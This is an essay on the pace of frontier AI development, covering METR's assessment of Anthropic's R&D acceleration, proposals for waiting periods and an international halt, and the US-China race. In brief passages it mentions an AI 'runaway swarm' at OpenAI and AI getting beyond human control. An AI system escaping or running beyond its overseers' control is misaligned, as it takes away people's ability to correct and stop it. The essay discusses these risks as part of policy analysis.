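On 5 November the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The report is the best outside evidence so far of how fast an AI company is progressing. Anthropic had invited the researchers in, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

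From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and surveys of employees. They also interviewed about 15 people. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report how much the answer depends on the method:

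| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8, allowing for uncertainty in the scores) |
| Other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the METR team, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

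The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the cause. Its researchers guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told them that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

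In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how this could be true even if the company as a whole is only twice as fast. AI improves through both better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

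Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and computing power matter equally, and only the labour speeds up, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of the labour. The researchers must then be working 4 to 9 times as fast. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra thinks the true figure may now be about 10. This makes the staff's answer believable but doesn't confirm it, since 4 and 12 are far apart and METR considered the polls very loose evidence.

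Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy on new models, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

The speedup METR measured at Anthropic began in October 2025, and METR finished collecting evidence less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay, so the dates don't quite support the conclusion that he asked everyone to slow down while his own company doubled its speed. Faster progress was also one of his reasons for writing, so METR partly confirmed what he had said. But nothing prevented Anthropic from bringing its pace back down. As Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, "The labs could choose to stop." Anthropic had evidently not slowed back down by the end of October.

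Anthropic's speed is consistent with all three explanations. Its leaders may have thought that slowing down alone would just let OpenAI take the lead, which would be a coordination failure if OpenAI's leaders thought the same about Anthropic. They may have overestimated the good Anthropic does by staying ahead. Or they may have known they should slow down but found the work and the money too attractive. METR measured the pace of research, not the leaders' reasons, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

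### Redactions and a threshold

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, and METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason for secrecy is fair if the details would help others go faster. An inspector who sees everything but publishes only conclusions is a reasonable compromise between secrecy and verification, if outsiders trust the inspector. METR published conclusions that Anthropic might not have liked, including that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration overall. That is some evidence against Karpf's prediction that the industry will capture its evaluators, though METR visited for only 11 weeks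 and Anthropic could refuse any of its requests.

The August report matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the policy defines this as progress twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. The public report said progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

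METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, in the document that companies file before selling shares, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

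If a company resolved to behave differently above 2, then found reasons to read every close result as slightly below 2, it would be weak-willed in Richard Holton's sense. But reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company can honestly be unsure which side of 2 it is on. One way to tell the difference would be to check whether Anthropic is equally suspicious of results of 1.97 and 2.03, but outsiders can't do that while the evidence is redacted.

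### Fourteen days

In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside them. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole. He wanted states to be free to set stricter rules than any federal law, and he did not want a federal law to weaken companies' existing liability for harm.

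To limit self-improvement, he suggested requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic would start on its own with 14 days. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

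If METR is correct, a waiting period at least addresses the right cause. Suppose that Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and that AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed. Without AI's help, it would slow to about 1.2 times the old pace. But 14 days without one model would do much less. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every three months and stopped all research during each wait, it would lose eight weeks a year, and its pace would fall to about 1.7 times the old one. The actual loss would be smaller because research would continue with older models. A 90-day wait on the same schedule would be far more serious, because Anthropic could start using each model for research only when its successor was ready.

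The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly small. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the car would slow only to 85. He calculates that even if AI needed six more generations to get beyond human control, delaying each by 14 days would give humanity only 84 more days. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed this proposal, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defended it.

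Häggström's principle is hard to reject, but Amodei denies that he is on course to destroy the world. Even if Häggström's fears are justified, how much one company can achieve by waiting longer depends on the size of its lead and whether its rivals also wait. If Anthropic leads by three months and its rivals carry on, it can delay the frontier by about three months in total before another company overtakes it.

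Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days alone but asks for 60 to 90 days for everyone, as we would expect from a company that wants to slow down but fears losing its place. Amodei is now asking for a rule much stricter than Anthropic's own practice, which meets a test that Karpf thought he failed in September. But a company that expected Congress to do nothing could ask for the same rule without giving anything up. A common speed limit would also appeal to a leading company because it would make the lead easier to keep. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not require companies to sacrifice commercial advantage.

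Investors did not seem to think the voluntary steps would cost much. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since buyers may have been relieved about the risk of an accident or pleased that rivals might face the same limits. Still, steps that shareholders welcome are a poor test of a company's will to slow down. The six-week delay is better evidence of that will because it postpones a product, though only Anthropic knows whether it would have started in November anyway.

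Amodei calls his deeper reason for continuing the "Race to the Top". When new employees chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this influence makes AI safer overall than it would be without Anthropic. The influence is stronger if Anthropic leads, but he admits that leading "also accelerates the field", so he can't rely on the replaceability argument.

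Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing others into both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. Nobody has measured how much safer Anthropic makes its rivals or how much it speeds up the arrival of powerful AI. If the second effect outweighs the first, Anthropic's main failure is in its reasons, and more willpower from its leaders would not correct it.

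Some of this uncertainty could soon shrink if OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted a 60-day wait and let evaluators confirm it. Anthropic could then no longer cite its rivals as a reason to wait only 14 days. It would have to lengthen its wait or give a different reason for keeping it short.

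## Could AI development still be stopped, and at what cost?

If governments decided to stop companies from training more capable AI models, they would know where the training happens. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, not the Barnett who wrote about the "tech tree".) A handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. According to Carlsmith, the supply depends on TSMC, which makes the chips, and ASML, which makes machines that the factories need.

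AI therefore has few frontier developers and a chokepoint in chips, two of the conditions that seem to have helped restraint in the past. A government that controls chips can restrict the training of new models, much as controlling bomb-grade uranium restricts the building of bombs. Stopping people from using an existing model is far harder, because training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can copy them. The weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

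AI is also worth much more to its builders than blinding lasers or mirror bacteria were. Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion before selling shares. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. Matthijs Maas found that restraint was easier when a project had nothing to sell before it was finished, but AI companies sell one model while they train the next.

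The other conditions are partly met. The shock of OpenAI's runaway swarm helped change Amodei's mind. There is also a campaign. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and until the public wants it. A possible substitute is "tool AI", Anthony Aguirre's name for systems that do not combine all three of generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith suspects that people would have to give up more of AI's benefits than Aguirre hopes. Inspectors might be able to verify a halt, but nobody has built a system for doing so.

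### A draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at MIRI, describes what such a system might look like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought a halt would have to cover software as well as hardware, and the draft agreement covers both chips and research. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country.

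It limits training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses in total:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues set the upper limit low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations and would have been illegal under that limit. People could keep using existing models.

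Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden clusters using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. Inspectors would have continuing access to the declared chips to tell whether they were being used to train a new model or only to run an existing one. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and coalition members might take stronger measures to disrupt a project that continued anyway.

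A fixed limit on computation would not work for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve, or 27 over three years. A model that would take 2.7 × 10^25 operations today, far above the limit, would then take 10^24 and be legal. To keep excluding the same capabilities, the coalition would have to cut the limit to about 3.7 × 10^22.

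The rule about clusters would fail in the same way. Suppose that each H100 performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Sixteen of them would need almost four years to reach 10^24 operations, which is slow enough to discourage most cheats. After a 27-fold improvement, they could produce an equally capable model in under eight weeks, and the coalition would have to monitor individual chips. Threefold a year is the low end of the range Barnett reports. At the high end, 60-fold a year, the same improvement would take about ten months.

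For this reason the agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and notice if many of the best researchers disappeared into a secret programme.

Carlsmith considers detecting secret research on algorithms the most doubtful part of any long halt. A government can be fairly sure that a rival isn't building a new data centre, but not that it has no secret team working on algorithms with a hidden stock of chips. He compares the problem to Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention. If everyone else stopped and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, a cheat with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little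 over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a halt, because researchers need chips for experiments, though AI that does research could speed it up.

He also thinks it would be difficult to resume development after a pause. If a company wants permission to train a new model, inspectors must study its methods to decide whether the model will be safe. Within one country, inspectors can keep those methods secret from competitors. But an international body would have Chinese and American staff, and each government would expect its companies' secrets to reach the other country and speed up any hidden project there. A permanent halt wouldn't have this problem, but fewer governments would agree to one.

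Scher and colleagues say that governments lack the political will for the agreement they propose, and they suggest building up to it in stages. Their November 2025 proposal let existing models keep running because those models were not yet dangerous, and they hoped to stop development before AI could do AI research. AI has since begun to speed up AI research, so a halt that stopped training but left the best models running would have to include monitoring of what people used those models for.

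### The closing window

Barnett asks whether governments that one day want to stop AI will still be able to. He describes 15 developments that could take the option away and rates how hard each would be to reverse. These are the main ones:

| Development | What governments would lose | Could they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to many owners, partly through smuggling | Knowledge of where the big clusters are | With difficulty |
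| More countries learn to make AI chips | A short list of factories to watch | With difficulty |
| Companies learn to train one model across many small sites | The need for a large, visible data centre | With difficulty |
| Algorithms improve | A stable limit on computation | Almost impossible |
| Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model | The option of policing training alone | Almost impossible |
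| Somebody releases that model's weights | Control over who runs it | Almost impossible |
| People and businesses come to depend on AI | Public support for a halt | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain political influence | Freedom to regulate them | Yes |
| Major powers refuse inspections | Assurance that rivals have stopped | Yes |

Some of these problems make others worse. As algorithms improve, a stock of smuggled chips that was too small to matter becomes large enough to train a dangerous system. Governments may also add to the hidden stock, since a state that expects a ban has a reason to hoard chips before it starts. Few states will want foreigners counting the chips in their military data centres.

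The row about training a dangerous model matters most for the timing of a halt. During training, companies spread a model over many chips and save many copies of it. A company that later promised to delete the model could not prove that no copy survived. Inspectors could check South Africa's uranium because any missing material would leave a gap in the accounts, but copying a file leaves no such gap because the original stays where it was.

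Forgetting how to train AI models would not help much either. The people who train them surely have tacit knowledge, as bomb designers do, and it might fade during a long halt, but people could still use finished models without knowing how to make them.

Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody will be able to tell when it has become too late to stop AI development. No one knows how many scattered chips are too many, and until a model has finished training, no one knows what it will be able to do. He wants governments to track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips remotely, make companies report what their models can do, and talk to China, but he doesn't propose stopping now.

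*The Closing Window* explains well how each loss would happen, but it gives no dates or probabilities, and its ratings are the judgement of someone who helped write the agreement he wants to keep possible. The wide range for algorithmic progress shows how uncertain the timing is. Still, he thinks governments could reverse three of the five political obstacles on his full list, including companies' lobbying and the refusal of inspections. Most of the technical obstacles are harder to undo. A government that waits for politics to improve may therefore lose the means to act in the meantime.

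### How much one side can slow down

Without an agreement, a country that wants to stay ahead can slow down only by as much as its lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage from September in which Amodei made this argument about China. He wrote that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that even if those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concluded that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China.

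Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead and its rival keeps its present pace. A leader that halts loses its lead after three months. One that drops to half speed loses it after six months, and one that drops to three-quarters speed loses it after a year. In every case, the leader ends up three months behind where it would have been. A milder slowdown gives researchers more calendar time with each model, but it doesn't increase the total delay.

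Three months is close to one recent estimate of the gap between open and closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models whose weights anyone can download with the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December the top open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, which scored 337 on a combined index of tests. The first closed model to score that high, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same method.

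Raschka's figure is the time between two dates, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. The figure does not measure how long Kimi's makers will need to reach the current top score of 368. It also compares open models with closed ones, not China with America. Either country may have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka acknowledges that the closed laboratories may have reached these scores privately some time before.

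Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to comparing models from different years on one set of tests, because each test belongs to a particular era. But other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports an average gap of about four months on Epoch AI's index and 4.4 months on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Brookings puts China's best models "several months or more" behind America's. These estimates are imprecise, but they are good evidence that the lead in capability is a matter of months.

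The lead in chips may last longer. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes the democracies' advantage in computing power as substantial, and a country with more chips might regain the lead after a pause. Followers may also slow down when the leader does, because they learn what is possible from each new model, as Soviet designers did from American hydrogen bomb tests.

Raschka's gap matters for containment as well as rivalry. If a public closed model turned out to be dangerous, governments might have only two or three months to negotiate a treaty before anyone could download a model that scored as well.

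Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei's argument leaves out several steps. A country can lead in AI test scores but trail in robotics, factories or cyber defence, and Amodei doesn't explain how a small advantage in models becomes military domination. Bauschard also finds it odd that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, then assumes it would obey the Chinese state. Amodei could answer that he fears both outcomes and doesn't know which is likelier, but the more he fears losing control of AI, the less reason he has to want to win the race.

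A long lead also has dangers. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that other governments may attack first if they believe American AI will soon threaten their survival. The United States could promise not to use AI that way, but a promise made now might not bind a government that later became overwhelmingly powerful. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more realistic while rivals are unsure whether such power is possible.

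China has so far treated the American proposals as hostile. Amodei's essay asked for a slower pace and tighter controls on selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". One Chinese commentator complained that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about the Baruch plan. In Washington, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China (Reuters, quoted in Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

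These statements show that an agreement is a long way off, but nobody has tested whether China would refuse a fairer offer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so a lead of a few months is not enough. He wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, going only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. The pause would use up some of the lead, so this plan depends on negotiators working quickly or on chip controls slowing China down.

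### The case for going on

Some people who could help stop AI think that stopping would do more harm than good. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about what AI can do, many people who could have been saved will die for each year of delay, and their deaths matter as much as those a disaster might cause.

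Carlsmith, building on work by Nick Bostrom, compares the lives a delay would save with the lives it would lose. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose that safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, an assumption that favors speed. A year's delay then benefits people now alive if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If a year of safety research cut that chance from 20% to 18%, it would save 160 million lives on average, compared with 60 million lost to the delay. If a later year cut it only from 5% to 4.7%, it would save 24 million and lose the same 60 million, so going ahead would be better than waiting.

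The answer depends on the assumptions. Bostrom puts the loss from each year of delay at 2.5%, because he assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. By that standard, even the first year of delay isn't worth it, and he supports a slowdown of a few years at most. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high. He also gives great weight to future generations, who lose little by waiting but would lose everything if humanity died out. If their survival is what matters, a year of delay only has to reduce the risk from AI by more than the yearly risk from other threats to civilisation, such as nuclear war and engineered plagues, which he puts at about 0.1%. The later year in the example would then be worthwhile too. On these numbers, he favours at least a few years of delay in a world that could manage it well.

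In the real world, he worries most that a global halt would concentrate power. A national regulator can approve aircraft without building any, but rival states have no neutral body to regulate AI in this way. The states might merge their work into one giant project, or one country might enforce the halt through military supremacy. Verifying that nobody was improving algorithms would require a surveillance system that he finds frightening in itself. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave superintelligence under the control of between one and ten people. Their reply is stronger for a halt in which nobody gets superintelligence than for one that ends with a single project building it.

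Carlsmith also thinks advocates of a slowdown have been too quick to dismiss the danger of authoritarian states gaining ground. Democracies might regulate themselves while others did not, or a long halt might give China time to catch up. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up America's technological lead, but think avoiding extinction is worth that loss. They are probably right for anyone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, as they say many experts do, but someone who puts it at 0.1% could reasonably disagree.

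Ending a halt may also cause harm. If governments stopped large training runs for three years but allowed research that made algorithms three times more efficient each year, the first company to resume could train a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation before the halt. Society would get several years of change at once. Banning the research on algorithms would prevent some of this, and governments could raise the limit on training runs gradually. Carlsmith prefers rules that require safety checks at every stage of development to a single pause that ends all at once.

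He concludes that governments should prepare to restrain AI and that a coalition controlling chips could probably prevent the most dangerous systems for a few years, perhaps longer. He doubts a halt could last for decades, but he thinks a few years would help a lot because researchers would make the easiest safety discoveries first. Scher and colleagues agree that a five-year halt might greatly reduce the risk, but they want to be ready for a much longer one in case making AI safe is harder than it looks. Nobody knows how hard it is, so the length of halt needed is also uncertain.

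If the reasons for continuing are good, a developer who acts on them has not failed. But the reasons don't all justify the same conduct. The hope of curing diseases supports building AI at whatever speed saves the most lives, which may be slower than today's. Fear of China justifies America going only as fast as it must to stay ahead. Fear of concentrated power is a reason to oppose some kinds of global halt, but not to oppose one company stopping. None of these reasons is a strong argument against tracking AI chips, because a government that is right to continue this year may be wrong to continue in three years.
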